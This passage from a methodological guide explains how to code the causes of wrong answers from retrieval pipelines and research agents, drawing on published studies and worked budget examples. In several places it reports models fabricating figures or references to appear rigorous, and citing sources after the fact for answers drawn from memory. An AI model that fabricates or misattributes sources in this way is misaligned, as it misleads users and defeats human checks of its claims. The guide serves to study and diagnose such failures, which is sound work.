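Only the "system failures" category deals directly with causes, and one of its three codes is for retrieval failures. The ten scientists did not use this category in the structured part of the trial, because recognising such failures takes knowledge of language models that they were not required to have. The cause is uncertain even in one of the paper's own examples of a retrieval failure, in which a pipeline reported the design of a microphone array as "not explicitly stated", although the whole purpose of the source was to explain that design. The paper suggests that the pipeline may have found relevant content but failed to recognise that it answered the question, which would be an interpretation error. A coder would need to see the retrieved sentences to decide which error occurred.

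The categories also overlap. The same wrong mathematical symbol appears as an example of both an incorrect answer and a formatting problem. This does little harm when a scientist is reviewing an answer, since the symbol needs correcting either way, but anyone counting errors by category needs a codebook rule for where to count it.

The PING taxonomy covers research agents. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, follow an agent through repeated rounds of planning, searching and summarising, and sort its errors into four types:

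- Propagation: the agent plans a sensible next step on the basis of an earlier false claim.
- Intent: the agent's plan departs from the request or ignores a condition in it, such as "full-time" in a search for jobs.
- Noise-induced: the agent finds important material but leaves it out in favour of less useful material.
- Grounding: the agent makes a claim that no retrieved document supports, or cites a document that does not support it.

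Grounding errors include most generation errors, and also true claims with the wrong citation. Zhan and colleagues count the two kinds separately. A single grounding score would have hidden that Salesforce's agent fabricated little but cited the wrong source far more often than the other five agents they tested.

PING has no code for errors that arise when the search engine returns the wrong pages. Zhan and colleagues treat the engine as external to the agent, which makes sense if the aim is to judge the agent. But if the engine returns only an outdated page and the agent reports it faithfully, the user gets a false answer that no PING code covers. A team that runs its own search engine would need to add a code for retrieval errors.

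### Few categories or many

More categories give an engineer more precise information but leave fewer errors in each. With 100 errors and sixteen types, the average type has about six, and some will have none. The classifier used by Leung and colleagues did not rank overchunking or semantic drift first for any of the 832 English answers. Long lists also tire people, as the ten scientists found with the 34 questions.

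A practical compromise is to use a few main codes with optional subcodes. Everyone codes the cause as retrieval, interpretation or generation, and coders who can read the trace add whether a retrieval error came from document cutting, the search or the reranker. If coders cannot apply the subcodes consistently, the main codes remain usable. A subcode is worth having if it would lead to a different repair. For example, search and cutting errors deserve separate subcodes because a search error may require rewriting the query, while a cutting error may require changing how the software cuts documents.

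### One code or several

Leung and colleagues had coders identify the earliest stage that went wrong in each wrong answer, then choose one or more error types within that stage. Martin-Boyle and colleagues applied every code that fitted, so an answer could be both incorrect and incomplete. Allowing several codes per answer preserves more detail but makes percentages easy to misread. In the second study, "incorrect" and "incomplete" make up 59 per cent of the error codes for questions about research methods. This is not the percentage of questions with those errors, because one answer can receive several codes.

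Coding each claim separately removes much of the need for multiple codes, and giving each claim only one cause code makes the causes' shares add up to 100 per cent. But a single code hides combinations, such as a failed search followed by an invented figure, so the coding sheet should have room for a note on anything else that went wrong.

### Causes, symptoms and consequences

Causes and symptoms belong in separate columns. If "wrong date" and "retrieval error" are on the same list, a coder who finds a wrong date caused by a failed search has two correct choices and no reason to prefer either. With separate columns, the coder records both, and the team can later check, for example, whether most wrong dates come from failed searches. A coder without access to the trace can still fill in the symptom column.

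A third kind of label describes an error's effect on the reader. The scientists who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues often called answers "misleading", but the team dropped the word from the list because many different errors can mislead. This kind of label, like severity, belongs in its own column.

A label should describe only what a coder can see. The most common failure on the OPPO team's list, at 19 per cent of the total, is "strategic content fabrication". The team defines this as the agent inventing professional-looking terms, methods or references to appear rigorous. A coder can establish that a reference does not exist, but can rarely tell from the record why the agent produced it, so "invented reference" is a safer label.

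### Codes for "source wrong" and "unclear"

Leung and colleagues leave faults in the documents out of their error categories. This can work in a controlled test, where researchers can check the documents beforehand. An organisation's own files are rarely as free of errors, so its codebook needs a "source wrong" code.

Coders will not be able to assign every error to a cause with confidence. The passages may be missing from the log, or two causes may fit equally well. Without an "unclear" code, coders have to guess, and nobody can tell those guesses from findings in the final count. Coders should record why a claim is unclear, because missing logs require better record-keeping, while ambiguous cases may require a better rule. If coders mark many similar claims "unclear" during the trials, the list may be missing a category.

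### A short codebook for the three causes

The coder uses the codebook below to assign one cause code to each wrong claim. The coder needs the question, the answer, the stored documents and the context that the model received.

| Code | Use it when | Do not use it when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval error | The documents hold the passage needed for a right answer, but it never reached the model | No document contains the answer | The model gives the 2023 budget, 3.5 million, because the 2024 record is missing from the context |
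| Interpretation error | You can point to a sentence in the context that the claim distorts, or to figures that the model combined wrongly | The needed passage exists but is missing from the context (retrieval error), or the claim shares only a word or topic with the context (generation error) | The model reports the approved budget, 4.2 million, as the final one |
| Generation error | Nothing in the context is a basis for the claim, whether the model invented it or drew on its memory | The needed passage exists but is missing from the context (retrieval error) | The model gives 4.6 million, although it had the 2024 record |
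| Source wrong | The passage contains the mistake and the model reports it accurately | The passage is right, but about another year or subject | The model repeats the clerk's typing error, 3.3 million |
| Unclear | The records needed to decide are missing, or two codes still fit after you reread the rules | You have not yet checked the documents and the context | The model gives 4.6 million, but the log did not keep the context |

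The earliest-error rule assigns an error to the first step that went wrong, so a figure the model invented counts as a retrieval error if the search had failed to find the right one. A team more interested in whether its model declines to answer when it should could reasonably choose the opposite rule, but it must do so before coding starts.

A separate column records the symptom: wrong number, wrong date, wrong name, wrong comparison or order, or other. A filled-in sheet might look like this:

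| Wrong claim | Cause | Symptom | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final 2024 road budget was 3.5 million | Retrieval error | Wrong number | The search ranked the 2024 record too low |
| The company reduced its liabilities by 50 million dollars | Interpretation error | Wrong number | The model added two figures from the context |
| The retailer's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange | Generation error | Wrong name | The passages mention New York but do not give an exchange |
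| The final 2024 road budget was 3.3 million | Source wrong | Wrong number | Tell the clerk's office |

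## Assigning a wrong claim to a cause

A codebook lists the possible causes, but coders also need a fixed order for checking them. A coder looking for the cause of a wrong figure will often find two or three that fit. Coders who check them in the same order are more likely to choose the same one.

### The questions in order

The coder first writes down the right answer and where it comes from, then works through three questions:

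1. Do the stored documents hold the right answer? If they do, go to question 2. If they don't, the search is not at fault. Code "source wrong" if the model accurately repeated a mistake in a document, and otherwise go to question 3.
2. Did the needed passage reach the model? If it didn't, code a retrieval error. If it did, go to question 3.
3. Does the claim distort something in the context? If you can point to the sentence or figures it distorts, code an interpretation error. If it matches nothing there, code a generation error.

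If the records cannot settle one of these questions, the code is "unclear".

| Question | Records the coder needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | The right answer with its source, and the stored documents as they stood when the pipeline answered |
| 2 | The exact context the model received. To say which part of the search failed, also the queries, the ranked results, the reranker's order and the points where the software cut the documents |
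| 3 | The answer and the context, plus any notes the model wrote between rounds of searching |

Question 1 can take a long time to answer. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three people each spent between 23 and 31 hours labelling failed runs by teams of agents. When an agent had browsed the web, they had to visit each website to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it. Web pages and an organisation's own files can change, so a pipeline should save a dated copy of each one it reads.

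Question 2 is about the context, which may not include everything the search found. Leung and colleagues asked their pipeline which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The search found the passage with one man's eight-year sentence, but the reranker ranked it too low for it to reach the model. A coder who saw only the search results would have answered "yes" to question 2 and blamed the model.

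Some agents choose which pages to open from a list of search results. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces five wrong answers from such an agent by hand. In three of them, none of the pages known to hold the evidence appeared in any search result. In another, three of the four relevant pages were in the results, but the agent opened a page about the world's largest mosques and named the wrong mosque. In the last, the agent opened a page containing the right answer, "Red", but replied "white". The mosque answer is a retrieval error under the three-cause codebook, because the model never received the text it needed. But the search engine had found relevant pages, so a team that studies agents should give this failure its own subcode.

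If a claim depends on several passages, the answer to question 2 is "yes" only if all of them were in the context. The automatic classifier that Leung and colleagues built used a looser test. It assigned an error to the writing stage if the share of needed passages in the context was above a threshold. Human coders had assigned 161 errors to the search, and the classifier assigned 40 of these to the writing stage. The threshold may be one reason, since a context can hold most of the needed passages and still lack the one whose absence caused the error.

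Before asking any of these questions, the coder should confirm that the run finished normally. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned a public collection of failed agent runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the program that coordinated the agents. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's original labellers had blamed the coordinator for four of these failures and other agents for 21. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same mistake with broken software, wrong permissions and malformed tasks, which can all make a correct action look like an error. Coders should set such runs aside and report how many there were.

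Here is how the questions sort the answers about the town's 2024 road budget, which was 3.8 million:

| Answer | Right answer in the documents? | Needed passage reached the model? | Distorts something in the context? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | Yes | No, only the 2023 record | – | Retrieval error |
| 4.2 million | Yes | Yes | Yes, it gives the approved figure as final | Interpretation error |
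| 4.2 million, from a record cut in half | Yes | No, the half with the revision is missing | – | Retrieval error |
| 4.6 million | Yes | Yes | No | Generation error |
| 3.3 million | No, the clerk mistyped it | – | – | Source wrong |

### Two hard cases

Suppose the search returns only the 2023 record and the model answers 4.6 million, a figure that appears nowhere. The coder answers "no" to question 2 and codes a retrieval error. But the model made up the figure when it could have replied that it had found no budget for 2024.

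The two defendants are a real case of this kind. The model answered that the man with four years had the longer sentence, but also noted that the context did not mention the other man's sentence. The reranker had dropped a passage, and the model had drawn a conclusion without any basis. The coder should record the retrieval error and add a note about the model. Otherwise the builders may improve the search without learning that their model makes things up when the documents don't contain the answer.

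An error is harder to assign to a cause when the source passage is ambiguous. Suppose the 2024 record lists only "Roads: 4.2 million (May), 3.8 million (September)". The clerk meant that the second sum replaced the first, but the model adds them and answers 8 million. This is a retrieval error if the council's September minutes explain the change and the search missed them, and an interpretation error if the minutes were in the context.

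If no document settles the matter, the best code is still "interpretation error", because the model stated as fact something the passage leaves open. The coder should add the note "ambiguous source", since the clerk's wording also needs correcting. Another team might code such cases as "source wrong". Either choice is defensible if the codebook states it before coding starts.

Coders who know the right answer will have trouble judging whether a passage is ambiguous, because the intended reading will seem obvious to them. A colleague who has not seen the answer should read the passage first.

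### How the counting rule changes the totals

The procedure above follows the earliest-error rule. A last-error rule would assign each error to the final step that went wrong, and a third option is to record every cause that applies. Suppose coders have 20 wrong claims:

| What happened | Claims | Earliest-error rule | Last-error rule | Multiple codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the passage and the model accurately reported another one | 6 | Retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval |
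| The search missed the passage and the model misread another one | 2 | Retrieval | Interpretation | Retrieval, interpretation |
| The search missed the passage and the model invented a figure | 5 | Retrieval | Generation | Retrieval, generation |
| The model had the passage and misread it | 4 | Interpretation | Interpretation | Interpretation |
| The model had the passage and invented a figure | 3 | Generation | Generation | Generation |

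The totals come out differently:

| Cause | Earliest-error rule | Last-error rule | Multiple codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 13 | 6 | 13 |
| Interpretation | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Generation | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Total codes | 20 | 20 | 27 |

Retrieval accounts for 65 per cent of the errors under the earliest-error rule but 30 per cent under the last-error rule, which makes generation the largest category. The pipeline and the claims are the same in both cases, so such percentages mean little unless the study states which rule it used.

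The human coders in the study by Leung and colleagues used the earliest-error rule because one early fault can cause several later ones, so repairing it may remove them all. The argument for the last-error rule is that a later step could still have stopped the false claim from reaching the user. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of 95 failed agent runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run ended. In 60 of those 68, the agents either never mentioned this evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. Someone who wants to add a final check to a pipeline would learn more from these missed chances than from the original fault.

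If coders can assign multiple codes, they have to keep looking for faults after finding one, and some will look harder than others. For most purposes, it works best to record the earliest error as the main code and later faults in a second column. Coders will need the second column, since in 34 of the 95 runs Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

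Their study also compares two rules on the same runs. The collection they used already had human labels for the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. For 88 runs, Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, read the whole trace and find the earliest fault that led to the failure. The two labels matched in 40 runs. Claude's label was earlier in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. It was later in 11. Some of the disagreement may come from Claude's mistakes, since the researchers had no second set of human labels to check it against. They did examine the 11 later cases by hand, and found that in most of them the human label marked a real error that the agents later repaired, while a different fault caused the failure.

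The earliest-error rule should therefore select the earliest uncorrected error. Suppose the first search finds only the 2023 road budget. The agent notices the year, searches again, finds the 2024 record and then reports the approved 4.2 million as final. The agent corrected the failed search, so the coder records an interpretation error.

### Tracing an error back to its first cause

In a pipeline that searches once, the coder can ask the questions in order. An agent that searches and reasons many times may make dozens of decisions, and the coder has to work out which ones led to the wrong claim. Coders usually start from the wrong claim and work backwards.

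Suppose a user asks an agent how much the town budgeted in 2024 per kilometre of road. The town has 100 kilometres of road, so the right answer is 38,000. The agent answers 35,000, and its trace has four steps:

1. It searches for "town road budget".
2. It receives the 2023 record and notes "2024 budget: 3.5 million".
3. It searches for the length of the roads and finds 100 kilometres.
4. It divides 3.5 million by 100.

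The agent divided its figures correctly, and the road length is correct. The wrong figure came from the note in step 2, which came from a record for the wrong year. The search returned that record after a query that did not mention a year. Only the user's question came before the query, and it gave the year, so the tracing stops at the query. The claim is coded as a retrieval error with the subcode "query".

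*Doctor-RAG* offers a test for that subcode. A valid query names the right entities, seeks relevant information and is specific enough. The query "town road budget" fails because it is too vague.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, collected thousands of runs by coding agents, which read, write and test software, and used backward tracing on the failed runs. For each one, an annotator started from the output of the failing test and found the step that had directly produced the error. The annotator then asked which earlier decision had led to that step, and repeated the question until the preceding steps contained no error or the cause had nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions. Li and colleagues call the decision at the end of this chain the error-critical step. Each error-critical step received a label from a fixed list, such as a wrong hypothesis, an edit in the wrong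 place or a misread test result.

The annotators had the task description, a correct solution and access to the environment in which the agent had worked, so they could check doubtful cases. When a step failed because of a network timeout or a missing software package, they marked it wrong only if the agent could have avoided the problem. When a step was ambiguous, such as a partly correct repair, they marked it wrong and noted the doubt. This default lets annotators move on but inflates the number of errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* more strictly requires a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence cannot distinguish between plausible causes, which is the better policy in a study that counts causes.

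Two annotators independently labelled a random 15 per cent of the runs. Their agreement on the error-critical step had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is a good result for such a difficult judgement, but the annotators were the researchers themselves, who knew the scheme better than new coders would. Each annotator also handled all 15 runs of a given task. This helped them learn the task, but an annotator who misunderstood it could have repeated the mistake in all 15 runs, and most runs had no second reader to catch it.

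Annotators find it harder to agree on an exact step than on a broader location. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers read complete traces of failed runs by teams of agents. Before any discussion, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was responsible.

Coders need to trace each failure to its origin because the same symptom can have different causes. Wang and colleagues had Claude label both symptoms and origins, and it gave 44 runs the symptom "incorrect verification", meaning that a check had passed something false. Sixteen of these failures began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a garbled handover between agents, four with a misread observation and two with a faulty task description.

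### Labelling every step that contributed

Backward tracing ends with one step. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, instead label every step that contributed to a failure. A step counts if it meets two conditions:

- It was wrong given the question and everything that came before it. For example, the agent invented a fact, gave a tool the wrong input or ignored an error message.
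- The agent did not correct the error later, and it contributed to the failure.

Under this definition, the contributing steps in the road example would probably be the query without a year and the note that recorded a 2023 figure as the 2024 budget. The division would not count, even though it passed on a wrong figure, because it was correct given the figures before it.

Yeh and colleagues do not require that correcting the faulty step would have made the run succeed. They argue that failures often come from several errors together, so no single correction would be enough. They also point out that annotators usually cannot tell whether a correction would have worked, because they have no perfect replacement for the step and cannot rerun the agent from that point.

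Of 100 failed runs, they set aside 12 in which the agent was not to blame and labelled the remaining 88. The average was 1.56 contributing steps per run, and the maximum was 12. The runs averaged about seven steps, so a long run would probably have more contributing steps.

These counts depend on detailed rules. For instance, Yeh and colleagues treat a failed search as normal exploration but count each repeat of the same query as an error. An agent that tries one bad query five times therefore gets four error labels, though an engineer would see one problem. Labeling every contributing step helps find all the places where a run could be improved, but it is less useful for a table of causes.

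### Running the pipeline again with the right passage

All the methods so far rely on reading records. A coder who can run the pipeline can also test a suspected retrieval error by putting the correct passage in the context and asking the question again. This is a counterfactual check of what would have happened if the search had worked. If the wrong claim disappears, the passage's absence was at least a necessary part of the cause.

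The coder should change as little else as possible. Giving the model only the right passage also removes every irrelevant passage that might have confused it, so it is better to keep the original passages and add the missing one. If there is no room, the missing passage can replace the lowest-ranked one.

Checking whether a system answers correctly when given the right evidence can produce opposite results for different pipelines. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from a retailer's texts and databases. When the researchers supplied the correct evidence for every step, 97 to 99 per cent of the answers were right, so finding the evidence was the main difficulty. *QO-Bench* (2026) tested questions whose answers are lists of events. Even with the correct articles in the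 context, a model got 570 of 735 wrong. It returned an empty list for 83 of 91 questions that required the overlap between sets of results. The model failed to combine facts it already had, so better search would not have fixed those errors.

Researchers can test other suspected causes in the same way. The retail study also supplied a correct plan or the correct intermediate answers, and in most cases this helped more than telling the system which data source to search. *DoVer* (2025) describes a general version of this test for teams of agents. It keeps a run unchanged up to the suspected step, edits that step, lets the agents continue and checks whether the outcome changes.

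#### Random variation between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an error may disappear on a second run even if nothing has been fixed. *Doctor-RAG* took questions that agents had answered wrongly and reran them from the start, with no diagnosis or repair. This corrected between 7 and 17 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the type of agent. The models were small, and the rate will differ elsewhere. At those rates, a coder who supplied the passage for 100 wrong answers and ran each question once could expect 7 to 17 of the new answers to be correct by chance.

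The remedy is for the coder to also rerun the question with its original context, as a control. If the model gives the wrong road budget in nine of ten runs without the 2024 record and in one of ten with it, the missing record clearly matters. But if the model is wrong in only five of ten runs without the record, one correct answer after adding it is weak evidence that the missing record caused the error. Pothuru and colleagues acknowledge that their rerun experiments need such a control, which they had built but not yet run.

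#### Errors with two sufficient causes

Suppose the search misses the 2024 record and the model answers 3.5 million. The coder adds the record, and the model now answers 4.2 million because it treats the approved figure as final. A coder who only marks answers right or wrong would see that the answer is still wrong and conclude that the failed search was not a cause. But either fault is enough to produce a wrong budget figure, so correcting only one leaves the answer wrong, and a coder using this check would wrongly rule out both.

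The coder can catch this by writing down the new answer. A change from 3.5 to 4.2 million shows that the record had an effect and that the first fault was masking a second. To confirm the second fault, the coder can add the record and also instruct the model to report the latest revision.

Even when the check succeeds, whether to call the error "retrieval" still depends on the counting rule. If the search missed the record and the model invented 4.6 million, adding the record may well produce the right answer, which would show that the error depended on the record being missing. But an instruction to decline when the context has no 2024 figure would also have prevented the false claim.

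#### Reruns of agents that search several times

After repairing one step in an agent's run, the coder must decide whether to keep the later steps as they were or have the agent redo them. Pothuru and colleagues compared the two methods by planting known faults in an agent's runs and testing whether each method could find the faulty step. In one set of tests, they changed a fact in the passages the agent had found.

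| Method | Fault in the first search: correctly located | Fault in the second search: correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| Repair one search and keep the later ones | 80 of 91 | 30 of 51 |
| Repair one search and redo the later ones | 84 of 91 | 7 of 51 |
| A language model reads the trace | 39 of 91 | 25 of 51 |

Both repair methods tried repairing the first search before the second and stopped as soon as the answer was correct. When the agent redid everything after the first search, it also redid the faulty second one, this time from clean documents. This could correct the answer, and the error would then be wrongly assigned to the first search, which probably explains the 7 out of 51. Keeping the later searches has the opposite weakness, because they may still reflect an early fault after the coder has repaired it.

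Pothuru and colleagues also tested a simple rule that attributes a failure to the first search whose passages lack the right answer. With a different set of faults, such as empty or irrelevant results, the rule correctly located 39 of the 43 in the first search and none of the 57 in later searches. It did well on early faults only because it picked the first search in 96 per cent of all failures. An early search often works properly without returning the final answer, since it may be meant to find a name that the next search needs. A coder who applies the earliest-error rule by picking the first step that looks weak will make the same mistake.

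In one of their examples, an agent is asked to name the president of a country that set up a truth commission with Indonesia. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search, and the agent replied that the president's name was not provided. Only the method that kept the later searches attributed the error to the second search. The simple rule and the method that redid later searches both attributed it to the first search, the language model to the third, and another rule to the writing of the answer.

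## Claims whose source cannot be seen

Even a complete trace, which contains the passages the model received and the answer it wrote, does not show which passage, if any, a claim came from. A coder cannot treat a citation as a record of the claim's source, because a model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that supports the claim.

### Support and origin

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation is a correct one whose document was also in the model's context and had a causal effect on the statement.

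Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. One document in the context states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite the first document. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and the output is identical to that of a model that relied on the document. If the model instead cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for finding a source for an answer already formed.

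Some pipelines generate the answer first and then search for documents that support it, so their citations cannot show what the answer came from. When a model generates the answer and the citations together, a citation may name a source the model used, but nothing guarantees that it does.

This affects cause codes as well as citations. Suppose the context holds the town's road-budget records for both 2023 and 2024, and the model gives the final 2024 budget as 3.5 million, which is the 2023 figure. It may have copied the figure from the 2023 record, which would be an interpretation error, or learned it in training and repeated it without using either record, which would be a generation error. Under the codebook's rule, the coder chooses "interpretation error" because the claim misreports a figure in the context. The rule keeps coders consistent, but the code then describes what the claim matches,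 which may not be where the model got it. This matters when choosing a fix, because labelling each record more clearly with its year will help only if the model was relying on the records.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built for pipelines, on questions with answers in Wikipedia. After the model answered, they took a short phrase it had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The added phrase gave no evidence for the claim, so a citation to the altered document suggests that the model was matching words.

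The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the researchers had picked that document at random. The rate was 57 per cent for relevant documents it had not cited before, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else.

Such rates need a control, because a model might cite the altered document even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ran each context with and without the planted words. For documents that the model had already cited for another claim, they first counted a citation anywhere in the answer. By this count, the rate was 79 to 90 per cent with the planted words and 100 per cent without them, because they had selected documents that the answer already cited.

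In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in relevant documents that the model had not cited for the claim, and counted only citations attached to that claim. The planted words led the model to cite the altered document in 9 to 15 per cent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

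They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model. The test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but the training clearly had not fixed the problem.

A citation that moves shows that matching words can affect which source the model cites. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model might have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong label. To find out where an answer came from, researchers have to change the fact itself and see whether the answer changes.

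### Changing a value in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with numbers, mostly dates:

1. They gave a model a question and five passages, and looked for a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages.
2. They replaced that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
3. They asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

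For example, when they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model took the false date from the context and answered that Apple had released it on "June 29, 1967". When they changed a date for the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered correctly from memory that the empire began in 1037, but it cited two of the passages.

The models tested were five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Llama. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training sets.

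| Model | Claims from memory | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Within the Qwen family, the largest model relied on memory far more often than the two smallest, but the differences among the three largest are less certain. Factors other than size also matter, because the Llama model relied on memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size. All six models are small by current standards, so the figures do not show how often the leading commercial models rely on memory.

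The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-14B, 8.5 per cent of claims came from memory when the date was off by 2 to 5 years, 13.3 per cent when it was off by 18 to 40 years (the setting used in the table), and 17.6 per cent when it was off by 120 to 200 years. A model is right to reject an absurd date, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible text. The smallest change is closest to ordinary use, but even then the test shows only whether the answer follows memory or the passage when the two conflict. When they agree, as they usually do, both may contribute to the answer.

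The method covers only claims that contain a number. About 70 per cent of answers in the main question set contained a suitable number, compared with only 17 and 22 per cent in two other sets. Abbas and colleagues discarded 19 to 24 per cent of the cases they tested because the second answer was inconclusive. If the discarded cases differ from the rest, the true rates may be higher or lower than those reported.

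#### Why checking for support does not reveal memory

Checking whether a claim has a citation does not help identify claims from memory. In the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues then tried a standard automatic check, in which a separate model scores how strongly a passage supports a claim. They measured how well the scores separated claims made from memory and claims drawn from the passages. A result of 1 would mean that every claim from memory scored lower than every claim from the passages, and 0.5 is chance. For all six models, the result was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Checking only the passage that the model had cited did not help either; the result for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.53.

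They attribute this to the model answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well, where even a perfect support check would pass the claim because the passage supports it. It does not fully explain the experiment, in which the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory. None of the 35 such claims from Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage containing the claimed number, yet the checker gave them higher support scores on average than the claims from the passages. A careful reader would have noticed that a claim of 1037 did not match a passage that gave 1866, so the result also shows that the checker was poor at noticing a changed number.

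A coder might instead ask the question without the passages, to test whether the model can answer from memory. If it cannot, the claim probably did not come from memory. Of the 205 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could not produce the number without passages, only six had come from memory. If the model can answer, the coder still does not know whether the claim came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without passages for 220 claims, but for 191 of them it had followed the edited passage.

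The best automatic methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. They averaged 0.79 on the same scale, which is too weak for practical use. Even among the claims that looked most suspicious, fewer than half came from memory. The methods also require probabilities from inside the model, which the leading commercial products do not expose.

#### What human readers added

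Human readers found a serious fault in the first version of the experiment. The software had changed numbers in the body of each passage but not in its title. In a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics", for instance, the body might give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the software counted the answer as coming from memory.

The readers had labelled the answers without seeing the software's labels, and disagreed with the software on 18 of 97 cases. Fifteen of these disagreements came from the titles. Abbas and colleagues then changed the titles too, and excluded questions that contained the number. The rate fell from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 per cent for Llama. Before the correction, the rates had ranged from 12 to 22 per cent across several models and question sets, and the researchers had taken this for a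 stable finding.

In a second round, three graduate students from outside the research team each read the same 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. They saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but not the software's label or which number was in dispute. Pairs of students agreed on 75 to 81 per cent of the answers (kappa 0.49 to 0.60), which is only moderate agreement even though they had all the passages and only two origins to choose between. The majority verdict matched the software's label in 83 per cent of cases (kappa 0.66).

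In 18 of the 20 disagreements with the software, the software had attributed the answer to the passages and most of the students had attributed it to memory. In 15 of those 18, the model's answer contained both the false number and an objection to it. For example, the model was asked when the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired. Its answer was the planted year, 2029, with a warning that the source might be mistaken.

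The students were partly right, since the objection must have come from the model's training, but the date came from the passages. A codebook should therefore state that the code applies to the disputed fact, not the whole answer. Abbas and colleagues suggest that readers also tend to blame the model for an obviously false answer, even when it has copied its source accurately. Coders can guard against this by searching the context for the false value before they decide that the model invented it.

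#### Using the test on a single claim

A coder who can rerun the pipeline can use the same test on one wrong claim. To find out where the 3.5 million came from, the coder changes it to 3.6 million in the 2023 record and asks again. If the model now answers 3.6 million, it was using the record. If it still answers 3.5 million, the figure probably came from memory.

The new figure must be plausible, and the coder has to change every copy of the old one, including those in titles, file names and tables. The coder also needs several runs with and without the change to rule out random variation, as when rerunning a question with the correct passage.

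### Products that show only part of the record

People outside the company that runs a commercial assistant see the answer and some links, but not the text that the model received. They usually cannot edit passages in that text and rerun the assistant either. People who code these errors from outside can therefore describe what is wrong with an answer, but they can seldom establish the cause.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large study of such products by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They saved the text of each answer, the addresses of its sources and the places where links appeared. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from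 opinion, and opinions the assistant had added.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20 per cent. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24 per cent. These were mid-2025 versions, and newer ones may do better. Each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material. The EBU suggests this may be why Gemini so often named a broadcaster without linking to it, so the sourcing figures may not apply to ordinary questions.

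The journalists rated what they could see, which was the answers. They chose "don't know" for accuracy in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, and equally rarely for sourcing. Project teams checked every significant problem the journalists reported, which would remove false alarms but catch few problems the journalists had missed. The EBU's account of its methods gives no measure of agreement between journalists.

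One wrong answer from the study shows why the cause is out of reach. In May 2025, after Leo XIV had become pope, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the current pope. One of the sources that it cited had the right information. There are at least three explanations:

- The search supplied an old copy of the page, or an extract that did not mention Leo. This would be a retrieval error.
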